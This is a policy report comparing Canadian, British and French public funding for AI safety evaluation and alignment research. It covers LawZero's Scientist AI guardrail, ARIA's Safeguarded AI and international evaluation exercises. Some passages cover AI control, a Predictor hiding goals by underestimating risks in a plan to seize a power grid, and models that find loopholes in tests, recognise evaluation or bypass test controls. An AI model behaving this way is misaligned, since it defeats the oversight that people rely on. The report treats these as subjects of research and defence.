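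France is not in the Five Eyes, but it may benefit from belonging to the European Union. In September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that the agency received the models late. If developers come to routinely send their models to European bodies, INESIA's members could contribute expertise to the tests without negotiating with each company, but they would have less control over the tests' scope and timing.

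### One institute or several

| | AISI | Canadian institute | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of the prime minister's department | Office in the industry department | No legal personality |
| Who does the technical work | More than 100 technical staff of its own | Mainly the National Research Council and CIFAR's researchers | Staff of ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN |
| Who chooses the work | The institute and ministers | The government for some projects, researchers for others | The members, under the SGDSN and DGE |
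| Early access to frontier models | Yes, when developers and the US government allow it | Apparently none | Apparently none |

French officials present coordination as a strength. Campus France describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the country's main existing specialists. France did not have to duplicate LNE's laboratories or compete with Inria for the same few researchers. It needed no new law, so it could launch INESIA before the summit. ANSSI also already had secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which take a new institute years to acquire. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe, although AISI was more than a year old by then.

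The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, had instead argued before the summit for a French AI authority. Its main task would be to rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced models, and it would also help companies manage those risks. The institute called such an authority an indispensable tool that France lacked. It would have had a head who answered for its findings and staff who could not return to other duties.

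That last point is probably the most serious weakness of INESIA's design. Suppose a developer offers France an unreleased model for ten days. Someone has to accept the confidentiality terms, find a secure computer, choose the tests and release perhaps a dozen experts from their normal work. AISI's director can do all of that within one organisation. In France the experts have four employers, each with its own managers and deadlines. If hospitals are under cyberattack that week, ANSSI will rightly keep its people on the hospitals. And if the test misses something important, each member can say that another was responsible.

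The SGDSN could reduce the problem by asking each member to assign named staff for a fixed period and giving one person authority over them. This would not require a new legal entity, and the members would keep their laboratories. But the team would need money, and a coordinating body without a budget has to persuade its members to provide it.

Canada's design has a milder version of the same weakness. Its institute has a budget to pay for projects, but CIFAR's academics work on grant timetables. The first ten awards came seven months after the institute's launch, which is quick for research funding but far too slow for testing a model before release. The National Research Council is better suited to urgent work because the government can direct it.

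Technical depth is harder to rank. Together, the French bodies have far more scientists than AISI, and Canada's academic researchers include some of the best in the world. But frontier evaluation is partly a craft that people learn by working with frontier models before the safeguards are finished, and AISI's staff have done this many times since 2024. French researchers may also be more interested in other work. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, recorded in Opecst's *Où va l’IA ?* (2026), Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria warned that AI agents raise many questions about cybersecurity and loss of control, but he was more enthusiastic about French work on methods that need less data and computing, as a way to avoid dependence on foreign technology. That is a reasonable strategy for French science, but it would draw good people away from testing American models.

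The Canadian arrangement has an advantage in independence because CIFAR is outside the government. A minister cannot easily suppress a grant holder's findings, and neither can a developer if it has given the researcher no privileged access. But INESIA and the Canadian office are both closer to industry policy than AISI now is. The DGE wants Mistral to succeed, and Canada's industry department wants Cohere to succeed, so evaluators at either body might hesitate to publish damaging results about a national champion. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but neither body has published enough for anyone to tell.

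The cost of coordination is hard to see, which is the main reason it looks cheap. A week of an ANSSI engineer's time costs the French state the same whether INESIA or ANSSI pays for it. Sharing buildings, equipment and management saves money only if the members would otherwise have built the same thing twice. Canada, by contrast, spends about C$10 million a year on its institute and can identify what that money paid for.

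There seems to be no published case of a frontier developer changing a model, a safeguard or a release date because of the Canadian institute or INESIA. Fixes like those Anthropic and OpenAI made after AISI's tests usually require early access and private reports to the developer, and neither body is known to have had both. The chance that either had caused such a fix by December 2026 is probably below 10 per cent. Canadian researchers may have had some unrecorded effect, for instance if a developer adopted a method from a CIFAR programme paper. If Canadian staff start working in AISI's testing team, some of their findings will reach developers through AISI's reports, and outsiders won't be able to tell which findings were theirs.

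## Paying for alignment research outside frontier companies

Much alignment research, unlike testing a model before release, does not require a developer's consent. A mathematician studying how training shapes a neural network, or an economist studying how to supervise an agent that knows more than its supervisor, needs only a salary and a modest amount of computing. The British and Canadian governments have paid for such work. AISI leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund that supports many projects around the world. Two larger commitments each back a single idea: Canada and Germany are paying for LawZero's Scientist AI, and the British research funder ARIA is paying for Safeguarded AI.

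### From application to grant

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, subject to financial and legal checks. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution and up to 500 on the timetable. AISI judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and whether the team seemed able to deliver.

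Shortlisted applicants then had about a month to improve their plans and budgets with a *research sponsor*, an alignment expert at AISI. A sponsor might easily favour a project they had helped write. AISI therefore had a separate panel assess the full applications before a selection board made the final decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

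The public funders include AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Canadian institute and Australia's safety institute. CIFAR, several philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. Apart from £5.6 million from OpenAI and C$1 million from CIFAR, the individual contributions do not seem to be public.

The fund normally gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million. It pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. This suits a large university better than a small non-profit that may not have enough cash to cover a month's salaries. In exceptional cases, AISI can make one payment in advance. Grantees can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and regular calls with their sponsor. Instead of a grant, a company may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Grantees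 own what they invent but must let the fund use it free of charge. The funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication.

### The first round

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5 per cent succeeded. Only about one in eight applications passed the outline stage, but 59 per cent of the shortlisted teams received funding. An earlier AISI scheme, for protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on, was similarly competitive, with 20 awards from over 300 applications.

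The sixty projects are spread across eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 countries got nothing. By the time of the awards, new funders had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. This average is approximate, partly because it is unclear how much of the £27 million is computing rather than cash. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also described the £27 million as "available" in February 2026, while AISI later described it as awarded.

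AISI had planned to assess all the outlines within a week of the deadline. For 800 applications, that would have meant more than 110 a day, so it had probably expected far fewer. It also planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, but did not announce the awards until three months later.

Many grantees come from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying what an AI system should remember or forget, and how rules and incentives could keep it under control. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can reach many different solutions, and nobody can predict which. Silverstein and a colleague designed one that should reach different solutions with known probabilities, which might let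 developers steer training towards better-behaved models.

The Alignment Project's £27 million fund (about $36 million) is large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Even if grantees take two years to spend the Alignment Project's money, they will spend about $18 million a year, 50% more than that estimate.

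### Canadian and French funding

CIFAR's C$1 million is about 2 per cent of the fund. It pays for four Canadian projects. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, which is about a fifth of the fund's average award. The four grants total C$660,000, and CIFAR could use the remaining C$340,000 to extend two of them for a second year.

Bei Jiang's work on rare failures is one of the four. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together without supervision. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying how much further training it takes to correct a model that resists correction, and whether such training can be trusted. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, will train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because the researchers know what produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned the underlying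 causes or only surface patterns.

These grants brought CIFAR's safety programme to sixteen projects. The others appear to be ten small "catalyst" grants from its first call and two networks, one on AI-generated evidence in court and one on inequality between languages. Even if both networks received the maximum, the sixteen projects would cost about C$3.4 million, an eighth of the programme's budget. Canada could therefore still fund much more alignment research in 2026 without new money.

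No French body funds the Alignment Project. The nearest French equivalent seems to be Inria's €13.5 million programme on AI evaluation, which focuses more on measuring how systems behave than on training them to behave well. French researchers could apply to the British fund, but France had no formal say in what the fund paid for.

### The second round

The British government promised in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

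AISI seems to have given no public reason, but it had lost several of the people who ran the fund. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team are among the founders of Geoffrey Irving's new non-profit, Resolution, and other members of the team are joining them. Resolution will be based mainly in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

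Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how quickly private funding can now exceed a public fund. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, promised the organisation $108 million, plus $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. The full sum is more than four times the Alignment Project's funding. The donor took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant, whereas AISI took almost seven months from opening its call to announcing the awards. But AISI had to compare 800 applicants fairly, which a private donor doesn't have to do when it backs people it already trusts.

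Britain's loss may be limited, because Resolution plans to publish openly by default and to give some of its money to other researchers. But the British government paid Resolution's researchers while they built a network of grantees, and an American donor will now have more influence over what they do next.

### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, won one of the sixty grants, although it had already raised about US$30 million from donors at its start, according to The Logic. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million, which is roughly the same sum in Canadian dollars. In February 2026, the Canadian and German governments named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The September commitment of up to C$300 million, which LawZero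 (2026) announced, is about US$216 million, or six times the funding of the whole Alignment Project.

Scientist AI responds to how companies train models today. They first train a model to predict human writing, which is full of people trying to survive, persuade and get their way. They then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both steps can produce *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They propose building a very capable system that predicts what will happen but has no preference about the outcome. Other software can then use the predictions to decide what to do.

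The first component prepares the training data. If a vendor claims on its website that a software patch is safe, the system records only that the vendor made the claim. Bengio and colleagues call this *contextualisation*. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs enter the data as facts. A model trained on these records should treat human statements as evidence to explain, instead of learning to talk like the people who made them.

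The second component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability one should assign after updating an initial estimate on all the evidence. For hard questions, another component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates the probability of each and combines the results. People can also inspect these statements as a line of reasoning.

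Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a vendor's patch on a hospital's server, and one in ten of the vendor's patches is faulty. The vendor calls 95 per cent of its sound patches safe, but also 80 per cent of its faulty ones, so its assurance that this patch is safe lowers the probability of a fault only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. If a faulty patch crashes the server a quarter of the time and a sound one never does, installing this patch carries a 2.1 per cent chance of a crash.

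The third component is a guardrail, which compares the odds of harm if the agent acts with the odds if it does nothing. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the server has a 0.5 per cent chance of crashing without the patch, installing it multiplies the odds of a crash by about 4.4. The guardrail takes the natural logarithm of this multiplier, here about 1.5, and blocks the action if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the agent may install the patch.

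Now suppose the patch fails an independent test that 70 per cent of faulty patches and 5 per cent of sound ones fail. The probability of a fault rises to 57 per cent and the probability of a crash to 14 per cent. The odds of a crash are now about 33 times those of doing nothing, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.5, and the guardrail blocks the installation.

A purely relative rule with the same threshold would allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 30 to 60 per cent, because the odds would rise only 3.5-fold. Designers would probably need different thresholds for different harms, and an upper limit on the absolute probability of the worst ones.

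### The 2026 safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. For example, it might repeatedly underestimate the risks of each step in a plan to seize control of a power grid.

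The first condition is that training must be *consequence-invariant*. It may reward a Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Developers could not choose between two versions based on which had better effects. They could record those effects and add them to the data for a later model, but the current model would not be rewarded for causing them.

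Bengio and colleagues then divide all possible Predictors into bands according to their *loss*, a measure of how far a Predictor's answers fall from the ideal ones. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

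The argument that R is tiny relies on harmful plans needing many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on forty separate questions. If a Predictor with no aim had an independent one-half chance of doing so on each question, the probability of it underestimating the danger on all forty would be about one in a trillion. If training increased that probability a millionfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would still be at most one in a million. If training increased it a trillionfold, the bound would be close to 100 per cent, which is too high to give any assurance.

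These numbers are only an illustration. The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they also assume that nobody has skewed the initial estimates or the data towards a harmful outcome. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with proposed experiments to test them. Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualisation must achieve but provide no finished algorithm for it.

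The guarantee also covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor. It excludes people who misuse an honest Predictor, attackers who feed it misleading text, interactions between several Predictors, and unintentional errors. Even a perfect Predictor could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal, because safety is defined relative to what the evidence supports.

### Objections to Scientist AI

The weakest point in the example is probably the assumption that the forty errors are independent. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that is wrong about how a type of malware spreads might underestimate all forty risks, so dangerous Predictors could be far more common than one in a trillion. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to give the steps behind a conclusion, and that training penalises a Predictor whose probabilities for those steps are inconsistent.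 This would catch many bad arguments, but a Predictor can be consistent and still wrong, especially where there is little data to contradict it.

Another objection is that a capable enough system may develop goals no matter what its training rewards. Predicting the world well might require something like planning, and a planner inside the network could pursue goals of its own. The reply is that training doesn't favour any particular goal, so a dangerous one would have to arise by accident and then persist while training pushes the system towards accurate answers. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a model rewarded for its effects on people, though it doesn't establish how many fewer.

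A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what its internal computations represent. A Predictor might contain information that never appears in its output. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would still have to give the guardrail a coordinated set of wrong answers, so the danger again depends on the size of C and R.

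The most practical objection is that companies sell agents, and the guarantee does not cover an agent built around the Predictor. Much of what makes current agents useful comes from reinforcement learning, which the Predictor's training excludes when the reward depends on outcomes in the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that building an honest system requires changes only to the training objective and data processing, but those are large changes for a developer that has spent billions of dollars on its current methods.

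Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail avoids part of this difficulty, because the company could keep its own agent. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a system that watches and blocks models already in use. The guardrail would still need to predict the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent does. If the best agents run on models that cost billions to develop, a guardrail with a tenth of the resources might miss their most sophisticated plans.

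*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. This seems right because, in the hospital example, an accurate forecast of a crash would be useless if the agent could bypass the guardrail and install the patch.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme, which began in 2024, aims for mathematical proof instead of well-calibrated prediction. It has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. Bengio joined it as scientific director in its first year, so he has contributed to the two most ambitious publicly funded programmes in this field.

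The method requires a *world model*, which describes how the relevant part of the world behaves, and a *specification*, which defines what counts as safe. Someone then has to produce a *proof certificate*, an argument that a given controller meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. Finding such an argument can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it quickly.

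A program might control the drain of a water tank that overflows above 100 units. In the world model, at most 3 units flow in per minute and the open drain removes 5. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100. The program opens the drain whenever the level is above 90. If the level is 90 or lower, it can reach at most 93 after a minute. If it is above 90 but no higher than 100, it will be at most 98. A tank that starts at or below 100 therefore never overflows, and the checker can confirm this without knowing who or what wrote the program.

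If a storm sends in 15 units a minute, the level can go from 90 to 105. The proof would still be valid, but the world model would be wrong. The risk of such errors is the main objection to the approach. Engineers can describe a tank or a power grid quite well, but nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how a population will respond to a persuasive chatbot, or a precise definition of harm that covers every case. Supporters can reply that many dangerous actions pass through systems that engineers do understand, such as industrial controls and computer networks, so proofs about those systems would still prevent a lot of damage.

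Real systems also involve chance. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads a project on *supermartingale certificates*, which assign each state of a system a number, zero or higher, that cannot rise on average as the system runs. If every unsafe state has a value of at least 1 and the system starts at 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent. To confirm that the number cannot rise on average, the checker only has to examine how it changes in a single step.

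ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, York, Bristol, Edinburgh and elsewhere that have worked on the theory. ARIA asked them to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. Together they are supposed to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Other teams are building a software platform and working on applications. Some theory projects have closed and others are still active. There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer using the programme's tools to verify a general-purpose model.

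The aim has also changed. ARIA set up the theory teams so that it could later verify "Safeguarded AI systems" against formal specifications. It now wants to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify other critical systems, including physical ones that software controls. Its open call is for cybersecurity.

One likely reason is that general-purpose models have become good at mathematics. Resolution's founders cite an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry as evidence that such models can now help with theory. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, a public programme has less need to train special systems for this, and the main difficulty becomes writing good world models and specifications. The new aim is more achievable and could make hospitals and power stations harder to attack, but it contributes less to the original goal of making a powerful AI system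 itself safe.

### New research or old research under a new name

Researchers are good at describing their existing interests in whatever terms a funder prefers. Some of ARIA's project titles, such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", could belong to an ordinary mathematics grant. Silverstein's optimiser also existed before the Alignment Project. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, which favoured people who already had a team and a partly developed idea. Applicants complained that this left no time to hire anyone, and AISI replied that they could include recruitment in their timetables.

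LawZero is probably the clearest case in which an award made little difference. Even if the grant was the usual maximum of £1 million, it would be less than 5 per cent of LawZero's initial funding. The C$300 million made more difference, because few donors could have replaced it.

A grant can redirect existing expertise even if it doesn't create any. Without AISI, Bergemann and Morris would still have studied information and incentives, but perhaps not in AI systems. Kahn could have used his simulated data only for physics. A sponsor who calls every month can also steer a project towards questions that matter for alignment, which a university department would seldom do.

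AISI is in the best position to measure how much research its grants added. It could check how many of the 41 shortlisted teams that received nothing did the same research anyway. Those teams were presumably not much weaker than the 60 that won, so the more of them that went ahead, the less the grants added. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind. Perhaps half of the funded work would not have happened by the end of 2027 without the money, but the public evidence is consistent with anything from a quarter to three-quarters.

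### Money from the companies

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains that outside researchers can explore theoretical ideas that do not fit any one laboratory's plans, and that its own methods may not work on more capable systems. It also says that its money lets the fund support more approved projects without influencing their selection.

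That statement deserves some weight because OpenAI joined after AISI had collected and reviewed the proposals, and it gave the money through Renaissance Philanthropy, which administers the grant. But Anthropic and Amazon had been members from the start, and the rules let each funder apply its own criteria. A company could therefore avoid funding a project hostile to its interests by choosing a different one, without needing a veto. The advisory board included Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

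Companies may also influence which research the fund supports, without anyone intending it. Developers welcome research on the mathematics of training because it might improve their products and creates no obligations. They would be less welcoming of a project to show that a company's published safety argument fails, and a researcher who hopes for a job or free computing power may never propose one. Irving and the other founders of Resolution stayed outside the companies partly because they "might need to yell" about bad results.

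AISI also has a conflict of interest, because it tests the models of companies that support its grant fund. OpenAI's contribution equals about 9 per cent of AISI's planned annual budget. The money goes to grantees, not AISI's testers, so it gives OpenAI little direct leverage over a test, but it gives AISI another reason to avoid a public quarrel. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) also noted questions about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its technology without depending on foreign companies.

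The closest link between the fund's advisory board and a grantee is through Bengio, not the companies. He sat on the board, and the fund paid LawZero, which he founded. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and there is no public sign that Bengio took part in the decision to fund LawZero. It would still help if AISI published who withdrew from which decisions and which funder paid for each project.

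Refusing company money would have cost the fund at least £5.6 million, or about twelve average grants. It might also have made the results less useful, since companies are a little more likely to read research they have helped pay for. The companies have probably not seriously corrupted the choice of projects. The greater risk is that the fund comes to rely on them and then hesitates to pay for research they would dislike.

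### Uptake by frontier developers

There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer changing how it trains or safeguards a model because of an Alignment Project grant, a CIFAR safety grant, Scientist AI or Safeguarded AI. The founders of Resolution go further, writing that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build models at frontier scale. Irving had led the research side of the Alignment Project, so the claim partly reflects badly on his own work, but it also helps to justify a large new organisation.

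It is too early to expect much, because AISI announced the first awards only in February 2026 and many of the projects may run until 2027 or 2028. Even successful methods take time to be adopted. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training models on human preferences in 2017, but OpenAI didn't make it central to a mass-market product until it released ChatGPT in 2022. Those researchers also had the advantage of working inside the companies that adopted the method, which grantees in Edmonton and Oxford don't have.

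Research by AISI's own staff is a more encouraging example. When they began work on *AI control*, which seeks to keep a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to, no developer had such defences in place, so they had to simulate the defences and then attack them. Irving notes in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that review what their AI agents have done, though he does not claim that AISI caused the change. AISI may have contributed, but Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit, did much of the early work, and the companies had their own reasons to watch agents that write most of their code.

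The chance that any of the publicly funded programmes had changed a frontier developer's practice by December 2026 is probably below 10 per cent. By 2030 the chance could be as high as 40 per cent, mainly because there are so many projects and only one has to succeed. A statistical method like Jiang's may be the easiest to adopt, since a developer could add it to its existing tests in a few weeks. Scientist AI would be much harder to adopt. Before relying on it as a guardrail, a developer would want evidence that it catches dangerous actions that cheaper monitors miss, without blocking so many harmless ones that customers switch it off.

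## Shared evidence: the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes

Most governments have too few specialists to follow existing AI safety research, and hardly any can test a frontier model. Canada, the United Kingdom and France have helped to fill this gap through the International AI Safety Report and the International Network. The report summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Through the network, the safety institutes and similar offices of ten members compare their methods for testing models.

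### Who writes the report

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it and housed the secretariat at AISI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the UK will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international host.

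For the second edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) states that they had full discretion over the content. Its contributors' pages list secretariat staff at Mila as well as at AISI, so the work has become partly Canadian. France has a smaller part through Carina Prunkl of Inria, one of two lead writers of a November 2025 update.

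In that update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only". A government's nominee can object to a sentence but has no formal power to remove it.

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement among experts instead of settling it by a vote. For example, the first edition set out three positions on whether people might lose control of AI systems: some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. This approach is honest, but a minister cannot tell from it how many experts hold each view.

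The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can use the same evidence. Evidence alone cannot determine how much risk a country should accept. In practice, though, evidence and advice are hard to separate. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes the 2026 edition as recommending several layers of risk management, including tests of dangerous capabilities and the reporting of incidents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Both descriptions are fair, because advice to combine several precautions does not settle whether a law should require any of them.

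### The second edition and its updates

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives its length as 220 pages, with 1,451 references. The main change since the first edition was the addition of two shorter "Key Updates" between the annual reports. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and risks, and the November one covered safeguards and risk management.

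Two of the main findings in 2026 were that capabilities had continued to improve and that models had become better at undermining oversight. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes examples such as models finding loopholes in tests and recognising when someone was testing them. The newspaper also cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding tool to attack 30 organisations. The tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human intervention, though only a handful of the attacks succeeded. Only Anthropic could see most of the evidence, so independent experts assessing such attacks depend on what companies choose to publish.

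Official documents that cite the report are easier to find than decisions that depended on it. In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor cited the first edition in its advice on frontier AI, and legislators drew on that advice for Senate Bill 53. But California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in August 2024, which the governor vetoed, so the state would probably have legislated without the report. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer changing a model or a safety policy because of the report.

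### Comparison with the climate panel

The obvious model for such a report is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Both the IPCC and the AI report summarise published research and avoid telling governments what to do. The IPCC works more slowly, taking five to seven years over a full assessment, partly because its 195 member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This can weaken the wording, but it also makes it harder for governments to dismiss the summary in later negotiations. Bengio's writers don't need government approval to publish an unwelcome finding, but governments are freer to ignore it.

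The United Nations now has a body closer to the IPCC in status, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including agriculture, culture and child safety, so the panel's scope is much wider than that of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, a problem the first International AI Safety Report had called the "evidence dilemma".

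The UN panel could eventually make the British-backed report unnecessary. Even then, the United Kingdom would have given governments a full assessment about seventeen months before the UN produced a preliminary one. The UN might well have created its panel without the British-backed report, but with less experience to draw on.

Even an annual report is arguably too slow. The 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete grows almost sixfold between editions. The Key Updates partly address this, but the first two came out within six weeks of each other, with long gaps before and after. The UN panel has also reacted between reports. In September 2026, less than twelve weeks after its preliminary report, it warned about AI agents that had breached safeguards during a security test, according to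 IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

Publishing more often would remove only part of the delay, because the report summarises studies that others must finish first. British ministers can ask AISI about this month's models. A government without such an institute may still learn more from a careful six-month-old account than from the latest company announcements.

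### The Network and its change of name

The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the International Network in San Francisco in November 2024, as BABL AI's *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco* reports. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. France joined at the launch, two months before it inaugurated INESIA.

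Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes committed in its *Mission Statement* (2024) to advance AI safety, help people understand the risks and suggest solutions that would minimise harm. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI and does not mention reducing harm.

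CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the network's renaming as a change of mandate as well as name. The American institute, like AISI, had removed "safety" from its name earlier in 2025. Keeping the United States in the group was probably a major reason for the new name, although no member has said so. The change affected the joint tests less, which had focused on measurement methods from the beginning.

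### One model, three sets of scores

The first joint test, in late 2024, shows why methods needed attention. American, British and Singaporean staff gave the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests. One consisted of school mathematics problems. Another checked whether the model could answer questions about a text and recognise when the text did not contain the answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, out of 100:

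| Institute | Mathematics | Reading | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, asking for step-by-step reasoning |

The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why the mathematics scores differed. The causes were the limit on answer length and the way each program picked out the final number. A program can mark a correct solution wrong if it cuts the model off early, or if it accepts only "18" and the model writes "$18.00". Once the teams fixed these problems, the scores nearly agreed.

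The model's reading score was more than nine points higher in the American test than in the British one because the American team had spent more time finding instructions that suited the model. Neither score was wrong. The American score was closer to what the model could do with help, and the British score to what an ordinary user might get. But if a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

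This exercise led the members to agree on the model's instructions beforehand for the cybersecurity part of their next test, and to all use Inspect, AISI's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that these changes shortened the review of results. Their use of Inspect is a small but well-documented case of institutes in other countries adopting a British tool.

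### Testing across ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Singapore then ran the French model Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 on all the prompts. Another language model judged each answer, and people at the participating institutes judged the answers in their own languages.

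Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. They do not say which model was which. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded most often. On privacy, however, the best other language beat English by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

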